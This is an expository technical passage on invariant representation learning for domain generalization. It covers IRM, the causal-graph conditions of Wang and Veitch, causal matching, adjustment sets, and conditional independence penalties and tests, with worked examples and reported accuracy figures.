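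The sufficiency condition comes from work on finding causes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from the fact that the distribution of Y given all its direct causes stays the same when something disturbs the other variables but not Y itself. Their method, invariant causal prediction, tests for every subset of the measured variables whether Y is independent of the environment given that subset. It reports as causes only the variables found in every passing subset. The set of true causes passes with a probability the user chooses, such as 95%, and whenever it passes, the method reports no false causes.

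In 100 simulated scenarios, this method kept the rate of false reports at or below 5%, while each of the alternatives reached 40% or more in some scenarios. However, it often reports nothing. This happens, for example, when two subsets with no variable in common both pass, because then no variable belongs to every passing subset.

The method cannot work on images directly, because the number of subsets of variables doubles with each added variable and no single pixel causes the label. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the subset with a learned representation. IRM looks for a representation φ such that the same predictor on top of φ(X) is optimal in every environment, and among all such representations it chooses the one with the lowest training loss.

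This is slightly weaker than the sufficiency condition, as an example from their paper shows. Let X₁ cause Y and Y cause X₂:

Y = X₁ + noise, X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The variance of X₁ and of the first noise term is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best prediction of Y from X₁ is X₁ itself in both, so X₁ meets IRM's requirement. It violates the sufficiency condition because Y varies more around the prediction in the second environment. Regressing Y on both variables gives coefficients of 0.09 for X₁ and 0.91 for X₂ in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. Because the coefficients change, the pair fails IRM's requirement. X₁, the only useful stable feature, would fail the marginal condition because its variance differs between environments.

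When the label has two values, the best prediction under the usual loss is the probability of the label, so IRM's requirement and the sufficiency condition are equivalent for all values of φ(X) that occur in every environment.

### The penalty in practice

Finding a representation with this property is a hard optimisation problem, because every candidate φ requires a search for the best predictor in each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, lets φ(X) be the prediction itself and tests only whether multiplying it by a constant would improve it:

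Σₑ [ lossₑ(φ) + λ × (slope of lossₑ(w × φ) at w = 1)² ]

Suppose colour is 1 for red and −1 for green, the label is 1 for high and −1 for low, and the prediction is v × colour. With squared error, the best v is 0.8 in the first training environment and 0.6 in the second. At v = 0.7, scaling the predictions up slightly would lower the loss in the first environment and raise it in the second. The slope of the loss with respect to this scaling is zero in both environments only at v = 0, so the penalty is positive for every other v. If the prediction is v × shape instead, the best v is 0.5 in both environments, and the penalty is zero there.

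Testing only the scale of the prediction does not always rule out the use of colour. Kamath and colleagues give an example in which 10% of the labels are wrong and the two training environments have colour exceptions for 20% and 25% of images. One predictor outputs 0.96 for high red digits, 0.29 for high green ones, −0.96 for low green ones and −0.29 for low red ones. It uses colour, yet its penalty is zero. Its training loss is also lower than that of the predictor that uses only shape, so it scores better on the IRMv1 objective. When 90% of the images are exceptions, its loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for plain training and 0.18 for shape alone.

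Adding more environments would not help, because for any fixed predictor the slope in the penalty changes linearly with the share of colour exceptions. If the slope is zero for two different shares, it is zero for all of them.

Li, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization*, enforce the full sufficiency condition with two predictors, one that receives φ(X) and one that receives both φ(X) and the environment. If the second has a lower loss, the environment still helps predict the label, and they train the encoder to close the gap. On a variant of the coloured digits, plain training had a test accuracy of 11.2%, IRM 58.0% and this method 66.9%. Accuracy rose to 74.2% when they also limited how much information φ(X) could contain about the image. Across seven collections of real images, the full method was better than 13 others by less than one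 percentage point on average.

### Three families of graphs

Wang and Veitch work out which causal graphs justify which condition. They assume that a hidden variable U creates the association between the nuisance factor Z and the label, that environments differ only in the distribution of U, and that U does not confound the relation between content and label. They prove that only three families of graphs meet these assumptions.

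| Family | Main arrows | Example | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | E → U → Y → C | disease and retinal photograph | φ(X) ⊥ E given Y |
| Confounded outcome | E → U → Y ← C | review and helpful votes | φ(X) ⊥ E |
| Confounded descendant | E → U → C → Y | medical tests and disease | Y ⊥ E given φ(X) |

All three families also contain Z → S. In the first two, U affects Z directly. In the confounded-descendant family, U may affect Z directly, through C, or both. The label may affect S in every family, but S never affects the label.

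The first two conditions follow from the path arguments for tumour images and product reviews. The derivation of the third uses the fact that C is the only direct cause of Y in its family. Every path from E to Y therefore ends in one of two ways:

- If the path ends with C → Y, then C is a non-collider on it, and conditioning on C blocks it.
- If the path ends with an arrow out of Y, it has an outgoing arrow at both ends, because nothing in the graph causes E. Two arrows must then meet at a collider, and the collider nearest to Y is an effect of Y. C is a cause of Y, so it cannot be this collider or one of its descendants, and the path stays blocked.

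This gives Y ⊥ E | C. Conditioning on the whole image would also condition on the style part S, which is a collider on the path E → U → Z → S ← Y. In the digit data, 96% of red images of high digits have a high label in the first training environment, compared with 92% in the second. A representation that keeps both shape and colour therefore violates the sufficiency condition.

### Changing the share of high labels

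Wang and Veitch test the theory on the version of the problem with two features. In their four training environments, colour agrees with the label for 90%, 80%, 85% and 95% of images. In the test environment, colour agrees with the label for 10% of images, and half the labels are high. Shape agrees with the label for 75% of images in every environment.

In the anti-causal version of the data, the label is generated first. High labels make up 10%, 90%, 30% and 70% of the four training environments, and the shape then matches the label with probability 0.75. In the confounded-descendant version, the shape is generated first. High shapes make up the same percentages of the four environments, and the label matches the shape with probability 0.75. The colour depends on the label in both versions.

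They compare IRM with a reweighted form that gives each example the weight

P₀(Y) / P(Y | E = e)

where P₀ is a fixed reference distribution, for example half high and half low. In the anti-causal version's first environment, each example with a high label then counts five times and each one with a low label about 0.56 times. The models' outputs are log-odds, so a positive number is a prediction of "high", and a probability of 75% corresponds to ln 3, or about 1.10.

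| Shape and colour | Label causes shape: IRM | Label causes shape: reweighted IRM | Shape causes label: IRM | Shape causes label: reweighted IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, red | 2.53 | 1.16 | 1.1 | 0 |
| High, green | −0.93 | 1.08 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Low, red | −0.08 | −1.11 | −1.1 | 0 |
| Low, green | −3.19 | −1.03 | −1.1 | 0 |

When the label causes the shape, plain IRM's output for a high digit changes sign with the colour. It predicts "high" only for high red digits, so it is right for 42.5% of test images. Reweighted IRM almost ignores colour and reaches 75%, the best possible accuracy for an invariant predictor. When the shape causes the label, plain IRM finds the right answer and reweighted IRM learns nothing.

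The reason is visible in the share of high digits that have a high label.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Environment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label causes shape, original data | 25% | 96% | 56% | 88% |
| Label causes shape, reweighted | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Shape causes label, original data | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Shape causes label, reweighted | 88% | 56% | 82% | 67% |

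In the anti-causal data, the distribution of shapes within each class is the same in every environment. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a label given the shape also depends on how common the label is, so it varies across environments until reweighting equalises the label shares. More generally, Wang and Veitch prove that any representation satisfying the label-conditional condition has the same best predictor in every environment after reweighting. Reweighted IRM is therefore a weaker form of the label-conditional condition, just as plain IRM is a weaker form of the sufficiency condition.

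In the confounded-descendant data, the probability of a label given the shape is stable across environments before reweighting. Reweighting by label changes this probability by a different amount in each environment. Afterwards, neither shape nor colour has a stable relation with the label, and the only stable prediction is a 50% chance of either label for every image.

Here, balancing the classes before training determines whether the method works, because it replaces one independence condition with another. Developers often balance the classes and regard this as a technicality. Wang and Veitch report that it is routine with IRM and that papers often do not mention it.

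Because the experiment is very small, its result is easy to interpret. Tuning and overfitting can hardly explain a difference between four numbers. Wang and Veitch also avoided the proportions of wrong labels at which IRMv1 fails for the reasons Kamath and colleagues found.

### Why the original digits fit both graphs

In the original problem, half of the labels are high in every environment. Suppose the label is generated first and the shape matches it with probability 0.75. Then 37.5% of images have a high label and a high shape, 37.5% have a low label and a low shape, and each of the two mixed combinations makes up 12.5%. If the shape is generated first instead, with half of the shapes high, and the label matches it with probability 0.75, the percentages are the same, so no analysis of these data could reveal which causes the other.

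Shape therefore satisfies all three independence conditions. All the weights in reweighted IRM equal 1, so the two forms of IRM coincide. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that matching the distributions within each class could in principle solve their problem equally well, because the shapes and labels have the same distribution in both environments. IRM's success on the coloured digits is thus evidence that it can remove colour, but not that the sufficiency condition is better than the label-conditional one.

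### What the representation has to keep

Wang and Veitch state their theorem for every counterfactually invariant representation. This is correct for the anti-causal and confounded-outcome families. But Y ⊥ E | C does not always imply Y ⊥ E | f(C) for a function f, because C is the conditioning variable.

Suppose φ(X) is a function of C and Y ⊥ E | C. Then

P(Y = high | φ(X) = r, E = e) = Σ_c P(Y = high | C = c) × P(C = c | φ(X) = r, E = e).

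The first factor is the same in every environment, but the second, the mix of contents that share the value r, can change.

For a constant representation, the formula gives the overall share of high labels, which is 30%, 70%, 40% and 60% in the four training environments of the confounded-descendant data.

Informative representations can fail too. Suppose φ(X) records only whether the digit contains a closed loop, as 0, 6, 8 and 9 do. Recolouring the image does not change this. If half of the digits with loops are zeros in one environment and one in ten are zeros in another, then 50% of the digits with loops have a high label in the first environment and 70% in the second.

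The theorem therefore also requires that φ(X) keep all the information in C about the label, meaning that P(Y | C) depends on C only through φ(X). The first factor in the sum is then the same for every c that shares the value r, so the mix of c values no longer matters. A representation that records whether the digit is high or low satisfies this, because every high digit has the same 75% chance of a high label.

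The best invariant predictor, P(Y | C), always satisfies the sufficiency condition, so a search limited to representations that satisfy it can still find this predictor. But the search excludes some invariant representations. For example, a network that has so far learned only to detect loops would incur a penalty even though colour has no effect on its output, and the penalty could push it away from a feature useful as a step towards reading the digit.

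Peters and colleagues had already made the same point for measured variables, warning that an incomplete set of direct causes may not give a stable prediction. Other authors overlook it. In their work on the information bottleneck, Li and colleagues write that even a constant representation would satisfy the condition. For a constant φ(X), however, the condition reduces to Y ⊥ E, which contradicts their assumption that the label shares differ between environments.

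IRMv1's penalty is also zero for a representation that always equals zero, whatever the labels are, because multiplying zero by a constant changes nothing. Arjovsky and colleagues rely on the prediction loss to exclude this case.

### A hidden common cause of input and label

The derivation of Y ⊥ E | C assumed that C is the only direct cause of the label. Suppose instead that smoking raises both blood pressure and the risk of a stroke, and that nobody recorded who smokes. With H for smoking, X for blood pressure and a numerical outcome Y, such as a risk score, the graph contains the path

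E → X ← H → Y.

Blood pressure is a collider on this path, so conditioning on it makes the outcome depend on the hospital. The sufficiency condition fails here even though the full content part is available and the nuisance factor plays no role.

A linear example shows the size of the effect. Let

X = H + input noise, Y = X + H + outcome noise,

where H and the outcome noise have variance 1, all three terms are independent, and only the variance of the input noise differs between hospitals. Raising X by one unit always raises Y by one unit. A regression of Y on X gives a different slope:

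slope = 1 + Var(H) / (Var(H) + variance of the input noise)

The slope of the regression of Y on X is 1.5 at a hospital where the input noise has variance 1, and 1.25 where it has variance 3. A high X tends to come with a high H, which raises Y further, but this link is weaker when X contains more noise. Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables*, use a general form of the formula for this slope to show that the regression is not invariant.

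A weaker invariance does hold, because subtracting the causal effect leaves Y − X, which equals H plus the outcome noise and has variance 2 at both hospitals. If we subtract 1.5X instead, the remainder has variance 1.5 at one hospital and 2 at the other. Peters and colleagues suggested searching for coefficients that give the remainder the same distribution in every environment. Ordinary regression cannot find these coefficients, because the remainder is correlated with X.

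The causal slope of 1 predicts less well than the regression slope at each of the two hospitals. Its mean squared error is 2 at both, compared with 1.5 and 1.75 for the regression slopes, but its error does not grow with the input noise. At a third hospital where the input noise has variance 8, the regression slope of 1.5 would have an error of 3.25, while the causal slope would still have an error of 2.

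Borriero and colleagues show that a hidden intermediate step, X → H → Y, does no harm, because the observed causes of H take its place as causes of Y. If X and Y have a hidden common cause, however, only the distribution of the remainder is stable, and their test needs instrumental variables, which affect X and affect Y only through X. In 50 simulated data sets with hidden common causes, this test found the correct set of causes 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a test that ignored the confounding.

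They also analysed measurements of proteins and other molecules in cells under different chemical treatments. When they removed one molecule from the data to create a hidden common cause, the remaining two causes no longer passed the strict test but did pass the weaker one.

A hidden common cause of the label and the style part is harmless by comparison. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) includes a version of the coloured digits in which the colour depends on whether the label is wrong, not on the label itself, so the random error is a common cause of label and colour. Conditioning on shape does not open the collider at colour, so shape still satisfies the sufficiency condition. With balanced labels, colour alone carries no information about the label, but colour and shape together help a model predict which labels are wrong.

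A training method may also not need the condition to hold exactly. In simulations by Arjovsky and colleagues, some with hidden common causes, IRM estimated the causal coefficients more accurately than plain regression or invariant causal prediction. IRM's penalty discourages changes between environments but does not forbid them.

### When the label's own mechanism changes

The sufficiency condition also fails if the environment affects the label directly, for example if one hospital has a treatment that lowers the risk of stroke at every blood pressure. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (Goddard and Xiang, 2026) shows that prediction is still possible if some effect of the label is stable.

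Suppose that patients with a given blood pressure x have an average symptom score of 8 if they have had a stroke and 2 if they have not, and that these averages are the same at every hospital. At a new hospital, let p be the unknown share of patients with blood pressure x who have had a stroke. Their average score is

8p + 2(1 − p).

If the average is 3.5, then p is 25%. The two class averages come from labelled data at the training hospitals, and the overall average comes from the new hospital's unlabelled data. The calculation resembles the earlier one for estimating a hospital's disease rate, but it is done separately at each blood pressure. This allows the relation between blood pressure and strokes to change. The calculation works only if the two class averages differ.

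The method did better than every alternative Goddard and Xiang tried, including other invariance methods, on both simulated data and measurements from a light tunnel, an optical device whose physical settings experimenters can change.

### A few labelled examples from the new environment

Developers often have a few labelled examples from the setting where they want to use a model. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies when knowing the causal graph helps in this situation. In its example, a model predicts skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms. The old and new populations differ in skin tone, which changes the first symptom, and nobody knows whether the second changes too. A predictor that uses only the causes is safe. Adding the second symptom makes it more accurate if that symptom has not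 changed, but unreliable if it has.

The labelled examples can settle the choice if the candidates' errors in the new population differ by enough. For linear regression with plenty of data from the old population, and with limits on how far the inputs shift, the necessary gap is of the order of

log(number of candidates) / number of labelled examples.

Four times as many examples therefore make it possible to detect a gap a quarter as large. Comparing the candidates' average errors on the examples may be less efficient, since quadrupling the examples can then only halve the necessary gap. Kostin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can reliably match the better candidate if the gap is much smaller than the formula requires. Large shifts between populations tend to produce large gaps, so causal knowledge helps most when the new environment is very different from the old one.

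## Several images of the same object: confounding within a class

In the tumour example, the hospitals differed in how many of their patients had tumours. Conditioning on the label removed that difference, but it cannot remove differences between the tumours themselves. Suppose 80% of old patients with a disease have large lesions, compared with 40% of young ones. At one hospital 80% of the ill patients are old, and at another 20% are. Large lesions then appear in 72% of the first hospital's images of ill patients (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4) and 48% of the second's. Neither hospital makes lesions larger, so lesion size belongs to the content part. But a label-conditional penalty would discourage the model from using it, just as it would for a difference in staining.

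*Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2021) argues that such variation within a class is common. For example, people write the same digit in different ways, and patients with the same disease have different bodies.

### The path through the object

Mahajan and colleagues treat each image as a picture of an object, O. An object may be a patient who has scans at two hospitals, or a handwritten digit that appears at several angles. With E for the environment, C for content and S for style, their graph is

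Y* → O → C → Y and O → S ← E

and the image combines C and S. Y* is the true class, such as the disease a patient has. Y is the label that an annotator assigns on the basis of the content. The graph therefore covers both the view that the class causes the image and the view that the image causes the label.

A dashed line in the graph marks an association between objects and environments. If a common cause U, such as age, produces it, the graph contains the path

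C ← O ← U → E.

This path has no collider and does not pass through Y* or Y, so it is open whether or not we condition on the class. Only conditioning on O or U blocks it. So C itself violates both the marginal and the label-conditional condition.

The sufficiency condition, Y ⊥ E | C, holds for the annotator's label, because that label depends only on the content and random error. It generally fails for the true class, although Mahajan and colleagues write that their d-separation results hold for either version of the class. The object is a collider on the path Y* → O ← U → E, and C is a descendant of the object, so conditioning on C opens the path. For example, suppose half the patients at each hospital are ill, and healthy patients never have large lesions. Then, among patients without large lesions, 22% are ill at the first hospital and 34% at the second.

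### A representation that satisfies the condition and still fails

Mahajan and colleagues construct an example in which the label-conditional condition selects the wrong representation. Each input consists of two numbers, x₁ = c + a and x₂ = a. For instance, x₁ could be a camera's reading of a quantity c plus the camera's fixed offset a, and x₂ could be its reading of a blank patch, which shows only the offset. The label is 1 if c is at least zero. Within each class, c is uniform over the interval in the table.

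| | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset a | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| c in class 1 | 1 to 3 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| c in class 0 | −2 to 0 | −3 to −1 | −2 to 0 |
| x₁ in class 1 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 | 0 to 2 |
| x₁ in class 0 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | −2 to 0 |

In the second training environment, c is lower by 1 and the offset is higher by 1. These differences cancel, so the representation φ(X) = x₁ has the same distribution within each class in both training environments. A classifier that predicts class 1 when x₁ is at least 1.5 gets every training example right. In the test environment, it still gets class 0 right, but it correctly classifies only the quarter of class 1 with c above 1.5. If the classes are equally common, its accuracy is 62.5%. Any threshold between 1 and 2 fits the training data equally well, but test accuracy ranges from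 50% to 75% depending on the threshold.

The difference x₁ − x₂ recovers c and gives 100% accuracy in all three environments. But it violates the label-conditional condition, because within class 1, c runs from 1 to 3 in one training environment and from 0 to 2 in the other. A label-conditional penalty therefore favours x₁ over the correct representation.

The other two conditions do not exclude x₁ either. If the classes are equally common, x₁ has the same overall distribution in both training environments. It also satisfies the sufficiency condition there, since a value of 2 or more always means class 1 and a value of 1 or less always means class 0.

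### A simple feature and a stable one

The methods also failed in an experiment without such a contrived, exact cancellation. Mahajan and colleagues took a data set designed to show that neural networks prefer simple features and turned it into a problem with several environments. The simple feature is style, which is positive for class 1 and negative for class 0. In the second training environment, 10% of its values are noise around zero, and in the test environment all of them are. The content feature runs from −1 to 1 through seven slabs, whose classes alternate. In every environment, a random 10% of labels disagree with the slab, so a model that used only the slabs could reach about 90% accuracy in all of them.

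Plain training reached 57.6% accuracy in the test environment. The table gives the test accuracy (%) of the marginal and label-conditional versions of three methods.

| Method | Marginal | Label-conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | 53.0 | 55.9 |
| MMD penalty | 62.9 | 58.9 |
| CORAL | 63.1 | 64.7 |

The standard deviations between runs were up to about 7 percentage points, so the differences among these methods may be due to chance. Penalizing the distance between the representations of two points from the same slab in different environments gave 77.8%, compared with 59.5% for random pairs from the same class.

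The open path through the object cannot explain these failures, because the slabs had the same distribution within each class in both training environments. The content satisfied the label-conditional condition, but the simple feature nearly did too, since only a tenth of its values differed in one environment. Mahajan and colleagues conjecture that the network learns the simple feature first and then keeps it, because a slight shift is enough to meet the condition.

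They also state that if the content determines the label without error and has the same distribution within each class in every environment, then a representation that satisfies the label-conditional condition is independent of the environment given the content. Their proof relies on faithfulness, which a trained network can violate. For example, suppose half the sevens in each environment have a crossbar, and the images are dark in one environment and pale in the other. Let φ(X) record the digit and, for sevens, whether the image is dark or has a crossbar, but not both. The second entry is "yes" for half the sevens in each environment, so the condition holds. But among sevens with a crossbar, that entry reveals the environment.

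### Matching images of the same object

Conditioning on the object blocks the path between content and environment, so C ⊥ E | O. Since C is a function of the object, it is even identical in every image of that object. Mahajan and colleagues require the same of the representation: φ(x) = φ(x′) whenever x and x′ show the same object in different environments. Training minimises

prediction loss + λ × Σ distance(φ(x), φ(x′))

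where the sum runs over such pairs. In the camera example, an object with c = 1.5 gives x₁ = 2.5 in one training environment and 3.5 in the other, so the penalty discourages x₁. It gives x₁ − x₂ = 1.5 in both.

They prove that, with enough data and a suitable λ, this training finds the best classifier based on the content. The theorem assumes that the environment's effect on the style part is partly random. If every image in an environment undergoes the same change, a network can memorise how to undo that change for each training environment and still fail in a new one. In the camera example, a representation could subtract 1 from x₁ when x₂ is 1, 2 when x₂ is 2, and 10 when x₂ is 0. It would match every training pair but assign every test example to class 0. Mahajan and colleagues conjecture that limits on a model's size make such solutions unlikely in practice, because one rule for all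 environments is simpler than a separate rule for each.

Most data sets do not record which images show the same object. MatchDG, their algorithm for this case, estimates the pairs in two phases:

1. It pairs each image with a random image of the same class from another environment. Contrastive learning then moves the representations of each pair together and those of different classes apart. Every few passes through the data, the algorithm pairs each image again, now with the nearest image of its class from another environment.
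2. It fixes the final pairs and trains a classifier with the matching penalty.

The first phase leaves out the prediction loss, which could interfere with the search for pairs. A hybrid version adds pairs that are certain to be correct, each made up of an image and an altered copy of it, for example one with different colours.

In the main test, Mahajan and colleagues used handwritten digits and treated each angle of rotation as an environment. They trained on intermediate angles and tested on 0° and 90°. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

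| Training angles | Plain training | MatchDG | True pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15°, 30°, 45°, 60°, 75° | 93.0 | 95.1 | 96.0 |
| 30°, 45°, 60° | 76.2 | 83.6 | 89.7 |
| 30°, 45° | 59.7 | 69.7 | 80.4 |

MatchDG helped most when there were few training angles. About 29% of its pairs showed the same original digit, compared with 16% of pairs from an ordinarily trained network. When the experimenters varied the share of correct pairs directly, accuracy rose with it. Each environment rotates every digit by the same angle, so the theorem does not cover this experiment, but matching still improved accuracy.

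The gains were smaller on real images. On the PACS benchmark, plain training reached 85.7% accuracy, MatchDG 86.1% and the hybrid version 87.5%. Mahajan and colleagues also tested pneumonia detection on chest X-rays from three sources. They shifted the training images of patients without pneumonia downwards but left the test images in place, which made position a misleading clue. With one source held out for testing, accuracy rose from 55.1% with plain training to 58.2% with MatchDG and 64.3% with the hybrid version. With another held out, plain training reached 60.9%, and neither MatchDG nor the hybrid version improved on it.

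MatchDG requires each image to be labelled with its class and environment, and it assumes that two images of the same class always have more similar content than two images of different classes. The camera example violates this assumption, because values of c just above and just below zero belong to different classes. Mahajan and colleagues give a variant that satisfies it by widening the gap between the classes. The assumption may often fail in medical images, since an early tumour can look more like healthy tissue than like an advanced tumour. Matching also requires similar objects to occur in more than one environment.

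### Valid adjustment sets

The label, the object and the patient's age each block the relevant paths in some graphs and not in others. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, give a general rule for what to condition on. It uses the notion of a valid adjustment set, which comes from the estimation of causal effects. A set of variables W is a valid adjustment set for the environment and the representation if, for every environment e and every value r,

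P(φ(X(e)) = r) = Σ_w P(φ(X) = r | W = w, E = e) × P(W = w)

where X(e) is the image that would have resulted in environment e. The left side is the share of patients who would have representation r if all of them attended hospital e. The right side uses only observed data. It takes the share within each group, such as the old and the young, and averages these shares by the size of the groups in the whole population.

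For the lesions, suppose each hospital has 100 ill patients, so that half of all ill patients are old. The right side then gives 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60% for either hospital, which is correct because the choice of hospital does not affect lesions. Without adjustment, the figures would be 72% and 48%.

A counterfactually invariant representation satisfies φ(X) ⊥ E | W for every valid adjustment set W. When W is a confounder such as age, this holds because, among patients of the same age, the hospital a patient attends is unrelated to what the image would have been at any given hospital. An invariant representation would have been the same at every hospital, so within each age group it is unrelated to the hospital attended. For example, large lesions appear in 80% of old patients' images at both hospitals, and in 40% of young patients' images at both hospitals.

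A set that passes two checks on the graph is a valid adjustment set:

- It blocks every path between environment and representation that does not follow the arrows all the way from the environment.
- It contains no variable that lies on a path that does follow the arrows, and no descendant of such a variable.

The table applies these checks to the cases so far, with Z in place of E for the reviews. It leaves out paths that are blocked anyway.

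| Case | Path to check | Valid adjustment set |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour images without a confounder | none | the empty set |
| Tumour images with a confounder | E ← U → Y → C | the label |
| Helpful votes with a confounder | Z ← U → Y ← C | the empty set |
| Lesions that depend on age | E ← U → C | age |
| Several images of an object | E ← U → O → C | the object |

An empty set gives the marginal condition, and a set containing only the label gives the label-conditional one. For helpful votes, the label is not a valid set because conditioning on it would open the path. It also fails the second check if sentiment changes the text in ways that affect the votes, because the vote is then a descendant of the style part. Fawkes and Evans note that their rule yields all the independence conditions of Veitch and colleagues without requiring a discrete nuisance factor.

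More than one path may need blocking. If the hospitals also have different disease rates for reasons unrelated to age, there is a second path through the label, and the valid set consists of age and label together. A developer would then compare patients across hospitals within groups that share both, such as old ill patients or young healthy ones. This is possible only if each hospital has patients in every group. If one hospital treats only old patients and another only young ones, conditioning on age leaves no patients to compare between them.

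*DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2025) proposes making the representation independent of age, which is different from conditioning on age. For anti-causal data, it requires predictions to be independent of all recorded sources of bias, including confounders, within each class. One of its examples is a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease from the effects of age instead of from signs of the disease. In the lesion example, this criterion would penalise the use of lesion size, because size differs between old and young patients with the same disease. The criterion suits a developer who regards the effects of age on the image as misleading, while conditioning on age suits one who wants to remove only the hospital's influence.

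### Penalties for continuous variables

With two age groups, training can use the MMD as before, within each combination of age group and class. If age is in years, or the adjustment set includes blood pressure, few patients in a batch share the same values. Grouping patients into broad bands, such as "over 60", leaves some confounding if one hospital's patients are older than the other's within a band. Penalties for continuous variables instead use regression to combine information from patients with similar values.

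The Hilbert–Schmidt conditional independence criterion (HSCIC), which *A Measure-Theoretic Approach to Kernel Conditional Mean Embeddings* (2020) introduced, extends the MMD. At each value w of the conditioning variable it measures the MMD between two distributions:

- the joint distribution of φ(X) and E given W = w
- the distribution they would have if they were independent given W = w

With suitable kernels, the result is zero for almost every w if and only if φ(X) ⊥ E | W. The estimate for patients aged 63 comes from a regression that gives the most weight to patients of about that age.

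Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2022) used the HSCIC as a training penalty in *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*. In simulated data, where they could compute the true counterfactuals, they measured how much a prediction varied when they changed only the nuisance factor. This variation fell towards zero as they increased the penalty weight, and closely followed the HSCIC. On census data, with income as the label and gender and age as nuisance factors, they had to estimate the counterfactuals. Accuracy dropped at first and then stayed constant as the variation approached zero.

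Quinzan and colleagues also prove that a conditional independence can guarantee a version of counterfactual invariance that compares distributions. The result assumes that the causal graph is known and that different values of the unobserved causes always lead to different observations. It also requires more independence than the rule of Fawkes and Evans, who show that the independences in their rule do not guarantee invariance. In a test with pictures of simple shapes, Quinzan and colleagues wanted predictions that did not depend on a shape's horizontal position. To apply their theorem, they also had to make the predictions independent of the shape's size, colour and orientation, given its type and vertical position.

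No data can show how much accuracy invariance is worth, so they suggest choosing the penalty's weight based on how much accuracy the developer is willing to lose. The developer trains a model without the penalty, sets a limit on the loss in accuracy, for example 5%, and searches for the largest weight that stays within this limit.

Estimating the HSCIC takes three regressions, and two of them involve φ(X), so the program must repeat them for every batch as the network changes. Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, avoid this with a penalty called CIRCE, which needs a single regression before training starts. The lesion example shows the idea. Let E be 1 for the first hospital and 0 for the second. Among the 100 old ill patients, 80 attend the first hospital, so the average of E is 0.8, and among the 100 young ones it is 0.2. Subtract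 from each patient's E the average for that patient's age, and add up the results for patients with large lesions:

- For the old, 64 patients at the first hospital contribute 0.2 each and 16 at the second contribute −0.8 each, which gives 0.
- For the young, 8 patients at the first hospital contribute 0.8 each and 32 at the second contribute −0.2 each, which also gives 0.

If the first hospital's camera made every lesion look large, the sums would be 3.2 and 9.6 instead. The averages of E by age do not involve φ(X), so one can compute them once, on a separate part of the data, and reuse them throughout training.

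A single overall sum could miss some dependence. For example, if a representation had higher values at the first hospital for old patients and lower values there for young patients, the two effects could cancel. CIRCE therefore uses kernels to check many functions of φ(X), of E and of the conditioning variable. With suitable kernels, CIRCE is zero exactly when the conditional independence holds. Pogodin and colleagues use the label as the conditioning variable and allow it to be continuous, but the same formula works for age.

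In a simple simulation by Pogodin and colleagues, the variation in predictions when the nuisance factor changed was 0.18 without a penalty and practically zero with either CIRCE or the HSCIC. Both penalties raised the mean squared error from 0.0002 to about 0.2. The methods differed on harder problems. When the conditioning variable had 20 dimensions, the HSCIC failed completely, while CIRCE still reduced the dependence. In another test, the model had to predict the camera angle from photographs of faces in which that angle was associated with the direction of the light. On images without this association, CIRCE did slightly better than the HSCIC.

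Researchers have since proposed other measures. Kavak and colleagues use conditional distance correlation, which compares the distances between examples and works for any mix of discrete and continuous variables. Computing it directly takes a table with n³ entries for a batch of n examples, but they reorganise the calculation to need only n². On six data sets, their penalties did as well as or better than existing methods and had fewer settings to tune. *Invariant Feature Extraction Through Conditional Independence and the Optimal Transport Barycenter Problem* (2025) first transforms the nuisance factor to remove its dependence on the label. In its simulations, the correlation between the features and the nuisance factor, given the label, fell steadily as the penalty weight increased.

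### Why conditional independence is hard to test

After training, a developer can test the marginal condition by shuffling the hospital labels at random and checking whether the dependence in the real data is stronger than in the shuffled data. No comparable test exists for conditional independence when the conditioning variable is continuous. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) prove that if a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution with conditional independence, it also detects any real dependence at most 5% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting independence at random in 5% of cases.

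*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin et al., 2025) illustrates the reason with an extreme case. Take a random number W, and let A and B each be the thirtieth decimal digit of W plus separate noise. A and B are independent given W, because W contains the digit they share. But nobody looking at the data would think to check the thirtieth decimal, so A and B seem strongly dependent and W seems irrelevant. For any real conditional dependence, one can construct a case of conditional independence that a given test cannot distinguish from it.

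The theorem does not apply when the conditioning variable is discrete, because one can then run an ordinary test within each group. Independence is therefore much easier to test when conditioning on the class and a few age groups than when conditioning on exact blood pressure.

In practice relationships are usually smooth, and a test can use this smoothness. Shah and Peters regress each of the two variables on the conditioning variable and test whether the residuals are correlated. Their test is valid if the regressions are accurate enough, but it misses dependence that cancels out on average. Kernel tests can detect such dependence, and He et al. show that their only difficulty is estimating the regressions. If the true conditional averages were known, there would be a valid test that detects any dependence given enough data.

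When the averages are estimated, errors in the two regressions can look like dependence. In two simulations by He and colleagues, the test wrongly rejected independence 21% and 10% of the time; the usual target is 5%. Testing on more data makes this worse unless the regressions also improve, because the test becomes sensitive enough to detect their errors. The method in *Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence* (2024) reduces the problem but does not solve it, according to He and colleagues, some of whom also worked on that paper.

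Training penalties have the same weakness. If the regression of hospital on age is poor, CIRCE can be positive for an invariant representation, and training will then discourage useful content.

### When the confounder is unmeasured

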